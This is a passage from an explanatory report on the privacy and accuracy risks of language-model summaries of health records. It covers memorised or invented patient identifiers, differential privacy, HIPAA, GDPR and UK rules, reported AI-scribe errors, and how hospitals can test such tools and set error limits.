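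In one case, the model gave alcohol abuse a lower probability as the patient's age in the prompt increased. This could simply reflect a general link between age and drinking, so only small changes to the prompt are informative. EHRMamba2 leaked little overall, and when given only the patient's age, it did not confidently predict any of the sensitive diagnoses.

The same idea would work for an added name. If "Joan Petrie" appears only when the note contains Ms Calloway's exact birth date, the model may have linked the two in training. If the name appears in summaries for many unrelated patients, the model probably just produces it by default.

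### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect the model. The training program caps the adjustment that each record can cause and adds random noise. For any possible set of outputs *S*, the method guarantees that

Pr(output in *S*, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(output in *S*, trained without it) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more protection. At ε = 1, including a record can make an output at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ (delta). At ε = 8, that limit rises to almost 3,000 times.

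Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, tested the method on 1,304 hospital notes in which surrogates had replaced the real identifiers. They fine-tuned three models, then prompted them to write new notes from key phrases in the originals, with the identifiers removed. The table covers prompts with up to 100 phrases from each of two extraction programs. It shows how many originals had at least one identifier reappear in the notes written from their phrases.

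| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 27 | 30 | 29 |
| Llama-2 7B | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 28 | 49 |

Differential privacy clearly helped GPT-2 but made almost no difference to Llama-3.1. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough on its own. They point out that the guarantee covers whole records, while a name is only a word or two and may occur in many of them. A patient with several notes in the training data also has less protection than one with a single note.

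The study did not test the models before fine-tuning, so it can't show how many matches were coincidences, but the guarantee implies a minimum. The team set δ to 1/1,304, which allows for one extra match across all the notes. If *x* is the expected number of matches when the model trains without the note in question, then 27 ≤ 2.7*x* + 1, so *x* is at least about ten. On average, at least that many of Llama-3.1's 27 matches would have occurred even if the model had never seen the matching note, and the true number could be much higher.

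The paper's two examples also look more like guesses than text memorised from training data. In one, the original patient works at "Alaska Air", the prompt includes the phrase "continues to work at Alaska", and the model writes "Alaska Airlines". In the other, the patient is a Mr Martin and the prompt includes the name of a Dr Easterling. The model signs the note "Martin Easterling, M.D.", using the patient's surname as the doctor's first name.

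Far more leaks came from the prompt than from the training. When Sarkar and colleagues left the identifiers in the prompt's key phrases, the number of notes with leaks rose from 27 to 293 for Llama-3.1 at ε = 1.

Szep and colleagues also tried differential privacy, at ε = 6. In Llama 3.2 1B, it cut the matches with names anywhere in the records from 1,604 to 161. The model produced 1,940 matches before fine-tuning, when it had no memory of the records, so differential privacy must have changed how often it wrote names at all. The team also noticed that models trained this way sometimes produced repetitive text, so part of the apparent gain in privacy may come from worse writing.

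### The Ethan Fraser header

These checks help with the unexplained record header that a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B wrote in the study by Hughes and colleagues. The header gives Ethan Fraser's date of birth as 28 May 2096 and the date an orthopaedic department admitted him as 28 May 2140. Both dates are in the future, so the header can't be an unaltered copy of a real record. MIMIC's makers moved the dates in its tables into the future to protect patients, and the model may have copied or imitated such dates.

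The birth date also suggests that the model made up the header. Fraser would have entered hospital on his 44th birthday, and about one patient in 365 is admitted on a birthday. A model inventing a header could easily repeat the day and month it had just written.

The name could still come from somewhere else in the training data. Hughes and colleagues did not find the record in their fine-tuning examples, but a search for the complete record would miss a header the model had assembled from several sources. In the family-practice study, 29% of the memorised passages joined text from more than one note. Searching for the name, the unit number and each date separately would be more thorough.

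Running the original Llama-3.3-70B on the same prompt would show whether the name came from the fine-tuning. Running the fine-tuned version many times would show whether it repeats the name Ethan Fraser or writes a new one each time. Neither test could rule out recall from Meta's own training data. Finding a real Ethan Fraser online would not prove that the model had recalled his name, because both names are common. On the present evidence, the model more likely invented the name than recalled it from a real patient's record.

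### Recall during ordinary summarising

Nearly all of these tests use prompts that encourage the model to produce stored text, so their rates don't show how often a model recalls a name while summarising. A model asked to summarise a document is most likely to reuse the document's own words. Recall is probably much rarer during summarisation, but none of the medical studies measured it. Li and colleagues leave summarisation to future work.

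Fine-tuning a model to write summaries would not necessarily erase text it had stored earlier. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Meditron on medical exam questions. Of the guideline passages that the model reproduced before or after this fine-tuning, it reproduced 62% to 87% both times, depending on the length of the prompt.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that general chatbots reproduce existing text even when nobody is trying to extract it. Most of its examples from Google's Gemini 1.5 models are stock phrases, but one is part of a sentence about a storm "which made landfall near Rockport on Friday, Aug", so reproduced text can include a specific place and date. Many websites would have repeated news of the storm, whereas a patient's next of kin may appear in only one hospital's notes.

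## What should be settled before such a model is used on health records?

A hospital needs to know that each name, date and place is right and belongs to the patient before it lets a model write summaries for its own staff. If it plans to send rewritten records to outsiders, it also needs to know whether any identifier remains. Published experiments tested other models on other records, so they can't settle either question for a particular hospital. The hospital has to run its own test, and someone has to decide beforehand how many errors are acceptable.

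### What the law makes of a missed or invented identifier

In the United States, a missed identifier has different consequences under HIPAA's two methods of de-identification. The Safe Harbor method requires a hospital to remove every identifier on its list and makes no allowance for a low error rate. If a model leaves one patient's telephone number in a record, that record is still protected health information, and the hospital needs another legal ground to share it, such as the patient's written permission. If it has already shared the record without one, HIPAA presumes a breach. The hospital must then notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach, unless it can show a low probability that the disclosure compromised the information.

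Expert Determination is less strict, because the expert can allow for an imperfect tool. Suppose an expert approves a release assuming that the tool misses one name in 1,000 and that only approved researchers can open the files. One missed name doesn't invalidate that judgement. If a later check finds that the tool misses one name in 50, the assumption was wrong and the hospital needs a new assessment.

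HIPAA also allows hospitals to share a "limited data set" for research, with dates, towns and ZIP codes left in, if the recipient signs an agreement on how to use it. Hospitals must still remove names, street addresses and telephone numbers. A tool that is good at finding names but poor at finding dates might therefore be adequate for a limited data set but not for Safe Harbor.

The GDPR and its UK version also require an organisation to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. A clinic can breach this duty even if nobody outside it reads a false entry.

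NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, published on 24 March 2026, distinguishes this duty from statistical accuracy, which is how often a tool's output is correct. A scribe that gets 99% of dates right has high statistical accuracy, but patients whose records contain wrong dates still have a right to have them corrected. They can also ask the clinic to stop using the disputed data while it considers their challenge. If the error has spread to other records, the clinic should correct those too.

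An invented name can be personal data, because the GDPR covers false information about an identifiable person as well as true information. Its right to correct false data would otherwise be pointless. If a model wrongly writes in Ms Calloway's record that Dr Okafor will see her in April, that is false information about her, and she can have it corrected whether or not a Dr Okafor exists.

A made-up name that matches nobody stops being personal data once the text no longer relates to an identifiable patient. But if a model adds a real person's name and telephone number, the result is a false statement about that person, who could reasonably call it their personal data. A common name such as Joan Smith, with no other details, is harder to classify because a reader couldn't tell which person it referred to.

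Safe Harbor covers real people's identifiers, so a purely invented name doesn't violate it. But a hospital that finds a name in a released record can't tell whether the model invented it without checking the original.

### UK guidance on AI summaries

UK guidance leaves most of the checking to the hospitals and practices that use these tools. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, belongs to the working group that reviewed NHS England's March guidance. Under that guidance, clinicians who use an AI scribe must check its notes every time and correct errors before adding the notes to the record. They should also delete details about other people that don't belong there, such as a sister's illness that the patient mentioned. The hospital or practice will very probably have to complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks.

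On 29 July 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set out in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* which of these tools it regulates as medical devices. A tool is not a device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review. A tool that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's electronic record is not a device either. Tools that suggest diagnoses are devices, and so are tools that save their own notes and order tests without anyone's approval. Most summarisers can therefore go on sale without medical device certification, although the MHRA describes hallucination as a known hazard and expects makers to reduce it through design before resorting to warnings.

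NHS England's advice is inconsistent on this point. Version 3 of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* appeared on the same day, with a section revised to match the MHRA's position. That section still states that a tool using generative AI for summarisation "likely would qualify as a medical device". The MHRA is the regulator, so its position should prevail.

Other safety rules apply whether or not a tool is a medical device. The supplier must prepare a clinical safety case under the standard DCB0129, and the hospital must prepare its own under DCB0160, including a log of possible hazards. That log should include a wrong next of kin and a summary filed under the wrong patient. The national registry of suppliers provides weaker assurance because suppliers certify themselves. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* explains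 that officials do only preliminary checks that each application is complete.

BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the MHRA's decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess. This objection is weaker for a single identifier, because any clinician can check a date against the appointment book. But a clinician who sees only a few dozen notes can't tell whether a tool gets one date in 100 wrong or one in 1,000. The law firm Mills & Reeve reported in *AVT* (2026) on 10 August that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has since launched an investigation.

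### Errors that patients and doctors have reported

On 31 August 2026, the press reported a warning from Healthwatch England about errors by AI scribes. None of the published examples involves a name, date or place. Stanciuc describes four:

- A scribe dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
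- A summary left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded advice to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

Stanciuc argues that no hallucinated fact misled anyone in these cases. That fits the first two, but the advice about Prozac was an invention.

Healthwatch England had already published the warning on 16 July, in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). The report drew on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 stories from people who chose to fill in a separate survey. The stories show that errors happen, but not how often. One patient found a clinic letter more accurate than earlier ones, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes.

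The lack of identifier errors in these reports is only weak evidence that such errors are rare. Of the 2,795 people in the poll with an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% weren't aware of a scribe, either because the clinic didn't use one or because nobody told them. People who don't know about a scribe have no reason to look for its mistakes. Those who do look may not think a misspelt street name is worth reporting, and may not know which doctor's name should be in a letter.

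AusDoc's *Doctors using AI scribes say hallucinations are ‘frequent’* describes an Australian case in which a scribe recorded a prescription for an oral contraceptive as being for a male patient, getting the patient's sex, an indirect identifier, wrong. Ars Technica (2026), in *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up*, reports that the auditor general of Ontario, Canada, also found made-up content in notes from AI scribes the province had recommended. The audit's tests used two simulated consultations, far too few to estimate an error rate for names or dates.

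Healthwatch England's *AI in NHS care*, from January 2026, describes a case where a recording stopped halfway through a consultation and the software made up the rest. The account doesn't mention a false name or date, but follow-up appointments usually come up at the end, so a model that invents the second half of a consultation could easily invent an appointment.

### Safeguards for summaries used in care

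The surest way to get a patient's name right is to have ordinary code, rather than the model, insert it from the hospital's database. The software can instruct the model to write placeholders, such as "[PATIENT] came to clinic on [VISIT DATE]", which the code then fills in. The code should also reject any summary in which the model has written its own version of a detail that the database supplies.

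This protection covers only identifiers held in the database. The name of a care home or of a doctor who telephoned may appear only in the text of a note. The database can also be out of date, so the code might list a former husband as next of kin. If a clinician has opened the wrong patient's file, every field will be wrong but consistent with the others, which makes the mistake harder to notice. NHS England wants scribes connected to the patient record system partly because copying and pasting between separate programs can put a note in the wrong record.

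Names and dates that the database can't supply need a check against the source document. Here is an invented, fuller version of Ms Calloway's note:

> Ms Ruth Calloway came to clinic on 4 March 2026 with three weeks of wheezing at night. Dr Mehta started inhaled budesonide. Her sister, Ellen Marsh, also has asthma. Next of kin: her husband, Paul Reyes. Review in six weeks at the Harbor Street clinic.

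Suppose a model writes this summary:

> Ms Calloway saw Dr Mehta on 4 March 2026 and started budesonide for asthma. Dr Okafor will review her on 15 April at the Harbor Street clinic. Next of kin: Ellen Marsh.

A program lists the names, dates and places in the summary and searches the note for each one.

| Identifier in the summary | In the note? | Result | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calloway, Dr Mehta, 4 March 2026, Harbor Street | Yes | Passed | Yes |
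| Dr Okafor | No | Flagged | No, the model invented him |
| 15 April | No | Flagged | Yes, it is six weeks after 4 March |
| Ellen Marsh | Yes | Passed | No, she is the sister, not the next of kin |

The program finds the invented doctor and raises one false alarm, but it misses the error that could do the most harm. Because of that error, the hospital might telephone Ms Calloway's sister instead of her husband in an emergency. The program also can't detect that the summary leaves out Paul Reyes, because it checks only what the summary contains.

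A better program would compare roles as well as names. It would flag that the next of kin is Paul Reyes in one text and Ellen Marsh in the other. It could also add six weeks to the visit date and accept 15 April. But the program would probably need a model to assign the roles, and that model could make the same mistake as the one that wrote the summary. Comparing the summary with its source doesn't help if the source is another patient's letter, because every false detail will match.

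The check also needs the original recording or transcript to search. NHS England says that clinics can delete both once a clinician has approved the scribe's summary, unless the clinic needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but afterwards nobody can establish whether the doctor said "15 April" or the scribe made it up. Keeping the recordings of a random sample of consultations for a few months would be a reasonable compromise.

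All of the NHS guidance relies on human review, which failed in the Annie case even though the reviewer had noticed the error. Some clinicians also report that they don't recognise their own notes or remember the patient at the next visit, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. A clinician who approves 20 notes from memory at the end of the day will probably notice a wrong diagnosis more easily than a wrong date. The software could show each flagged identifier beside the relevant sentence of the source, and ask the clinician to confirm the next of kin and the next appointment separately instead of approving the whole note with one click.

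### Safeguards for records that leave the hospital

When a hospital only needs to remove identifiers, it should choose a tool that marks them instead of rewriting the record. The hospital still has to measure how many identifiers the tool misses and how much medical text it deletes.

Some releases need a summary, which a model has to write in new words. A second pass can then search the summary for identifiers, but this step didn't always reduce leaks in the experiment by Hughes and colleagues.

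A second pass by the same model may also repeat the first one's mistakes, because a model that mistakes an unusual surname for a mineral may well do so again. A useful addition is a plain search for the patient's name, birth date, address and telephone number, which the hospital already has in its database. The search takes a fraction of a second, but it will miss nicknames, misspellings and people who aren't in the database.

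These checks also do little about indirect identifiers, such as Ms Calloway's job as a cable-car operator.

Restricting access reduces the risk from whatever the tools miss. Kuo and colleagues recommend keeping records in a secure environment and admitting only approved researchers, who must agree not to identify anyone and may see only the data they need. In their own project, which worked this way, researchers with NHS contracts read unredacted free text on NHS computers.

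An approved researcher can still recognise a neighbour in a record, and restricting access does not correct false details. It also makes findings harder for outsiders to check. If the environment includes a language model, the hospital should block the model's web access, because web searches made deliberate identification much easier in Wen and Li's tests.

### Planning a test of summaries for care

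Most published research on clinical summaries is a poor guide to how a tool will perform in a given hospital. In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Half used the MIMIC dataset, and 17 dealt with radiology reports. Only two tested a model on data from a different source (external validation), and only one analysed the risks to patient safety.

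Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft 20,000 discharge summaries a year. It should test the model on a random sample of its own recent records, with real names and dates left in. The sample should cover every ward that will use the tool and include only one record per patient, so that the results are independent.

It also needs a separate set of difficult cases to show how the tool fails. These could include two patients with the same surname, a letter that names several relatives, an unreadable scan and an empty document. For a scribe, the set should include a recording that stops halfway and speakers with different accents or speech impairments. The failure rate should come only from the random sample, because a rate that included the difficult cases would not apply to any real group of patients.

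The hospital should set a limit for each type of error according to the harm it could do. The limits below are examples, because the NHS guidance described above doesn't set any.

| Error | Possible harm | Example limit | Errors per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient name, birth date or record number | Summary enters another person's record | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| Wrong next of kin, appointment date or clinic | Hospital calls the wrong person, or patient misses a review | 1 in 200 | 100 |
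| Wrong staff name | Next doctor asks the wrong colleague | 1 in 50 | 400 |

The last column helps show whether a limit is acceptable. A board may be comfortable with one error in 200 but reconsider when it sees that this means 100 patients a year with a wrong appointment or next of kin.

The rule of three gives the sample size if the readers find no errors. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 if they find one error and 6.3 if they find two. The table shows how many summaries the hospital needs to rule out an error rate above its limit with 95% confidence.

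| Errors found | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 200 | Limit of 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 600 | 150 |
| One | 4,750 | 950 | 240 |
| Two | 6,300 | 1,260 | 315 |

The hospital should set the sample size and the permitted number of errors before it starts testing. If it keeps adding summaries until the result looks good, it will sometimes approve a tool that should have failed.

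At three minutes per summary, one reader would need 30 hours to check 600 summaries and 150 hours to check 3,000. A program can do most of this checking by comparing the patient's name, birth date and record number with the database. People are needed mainly for details that depend on the meaning of the text, such as who the next of kin is.

The readers need testing too, which the hospital could do by slipping in 50 summaries with deliberate errors. If the readers find 45 of them, they catch about 90% of errors. A sample of 600 in which they find no errors would then rule out only error rates above 0.56%, rather than above 0.5%.

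Comparing the model's summaries with those written by staff would show whether the model increases or reduces identifier errors, but this requires a large sample. If staff make an identifier error in 2% of summaries and the model in 1%, the hospital would need about 2,300 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. NHS England allows pilots of AI scribes to last up to four months. A large hospital that writes 20,000 summaries a year would produce about 6,700 in that time, so it could manage the comparison.

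### Planning a test of records for release

For records that leave the hospital, the test should count every category on the Safe Harbor list or its local equivalent, plus staff names if the hospital wants to remove them. It should report patients' names separately, because the overall score can be high even if the tool removes none of them. Only 31 of the 17,496 identifying words in the Oxford records were patients' names, so a tool could have missed all 31 and still had a recall of 99.8%.

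Patients' names are so rare in such reports that random sampling is an inefficient way to test whether a tool removes them. The Oxford records contained about one patient's name per 118 reports, so a hospital would need to check some 35,000 reports to find 300 names. Inserting 300 fictitious names into real reports, where staff tend to write names, would be much quicker. If the tool removes all 300, it probably misses no more than 1% of such names. The inserted names should be as varied as those of the hospital's patients and include some that look like ordinary words.

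With a miss rate of 1%, releasing 10,000 reports like Oxford's would expose about one patient by name. Releasing the same number of discharge letters at that rate would expose many more people, because the letters mention the patient far more often.

A test for names doesn't measure the risk from indirect identifiers. Kuo and colleagues suggest simulating realistic attacks, such as trying to link redacted records to public data. A hospital could give a few hundred cleaned records to staff who weren't involved in the project and ask them to identify anyone they can. If the records are going to outside researchers who can use an AI model with web search, the testers should try one too. They should run that test on fictitious patients, because each search could send a real patient's details to an outside company.

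### Who should decide?

The hospital, not the supplier, should set the limits, and it should make its own measurements of performance. NHS England advises hospitals to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also warns that a hospital may be liable for harm to a patient if the supplier doesn't accept full responsibility, which is a good reason for the hospital to set the limits.

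For care summaries in England, the Clinical Safety Officer could propose limits and the board could approve them, with advice from clinicians and patients. For records that leave the hospital, the data protection officer and the Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for protecting patients' confidentiality, also need to be involved in the decision. In the United States, the expert makes the judgement under Expert Determination, but nobody can approve a tolerable number of missed identifiers under Safe Harbor.

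The approval should cover one version of the model. In their joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask boards to make sure their contracts let them monitor performance throughout, including when the supplier updates the model. The hospital should repeat at least part of the test at each update, because a new version that writes better summaries could still handle names differently.

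### How much error is acceptable?

One argument for accepting some missed identifiers is that people miss them too. In the Oxford study, one clinician found 98.6% of identifiers and the best tool found 95%. Kuo and colleagues argue that perfect redaction is probably impossible without a lot of extra resources. A hospital that insists on it may therefore end up sharing no data. Kuo and colleagues also note that a program used for the MIMIC data had a recall of 94.3% in a test, and that those data have supported a great deal of research.

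These figures make the tools look closer to people than they were. The 98.6% is the share of a senior colleague's marks that another clinician also made, so it leaves out identifiers that both missed. The study scored the tools against the two clinicians' combined marks, which is a stricter standard. Kuo and colleagues also describe the fine-tuned AnonCAT as similar to the MIMIC program, but its recall was only 85%.

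A small difference in recall also matters more when records contain several identifiers. The Oxford reports had an average of 4.8 identifying words each. If misses occurred at random, about 7% of reports would still contain at least one after redaction by the clinician, compared with 22% after redaction by the best tool. Most of the missed words would be staff names or hospital details, so the overall figure isn't enough to justify either using or rejecting the tool.

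A hospital can also use a tool and have a clinician check its work. If the tool misses 5% of identifiers and the clinician misses 1.4% of those, about one identifier in 1,400 gets through. In practice more would get through, because some identifiers are hard for both to spot and people pay less attention to text that already looks clean. But the combination should still be safer than either one alone, and the clinician could concentrate on the types of record the tool handles badly.

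The argument for tolerating some errors in summaries used in care is that doctors' own notes also contain errors and take time to write. A study sponsored by NHS England found that AI scribes increased the time clinicians spent directly with patients by 23.5% and shortened appointments by 8.2%. A clinic that rejects a scribe because it occasionally gets dates wrong would forgo these benefits and still have the errors its staff make.

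However, a software fault can recur in every clinic that uses the software, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. The errors can also differ in kind. A doctor who can't remember an appointment date will probably look it up or leave it out, while a model may write a plausible date that gives the next reader no reason to check. A hospital should therefore compare the harm from each type of error as well as the number of errors.

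For records that leave the hospital, the acceptable rate of missed identifiers depends heavily on the recipient. In a secure environment, where a small group of researchers has signed an agreement and the hospital logs what they open, a recall of 95% can be defensible if the misses are mainly staff names. The same recall would not justify posting the records on a public website, because the hospital can't take back a patient's name once people have downloaded it.
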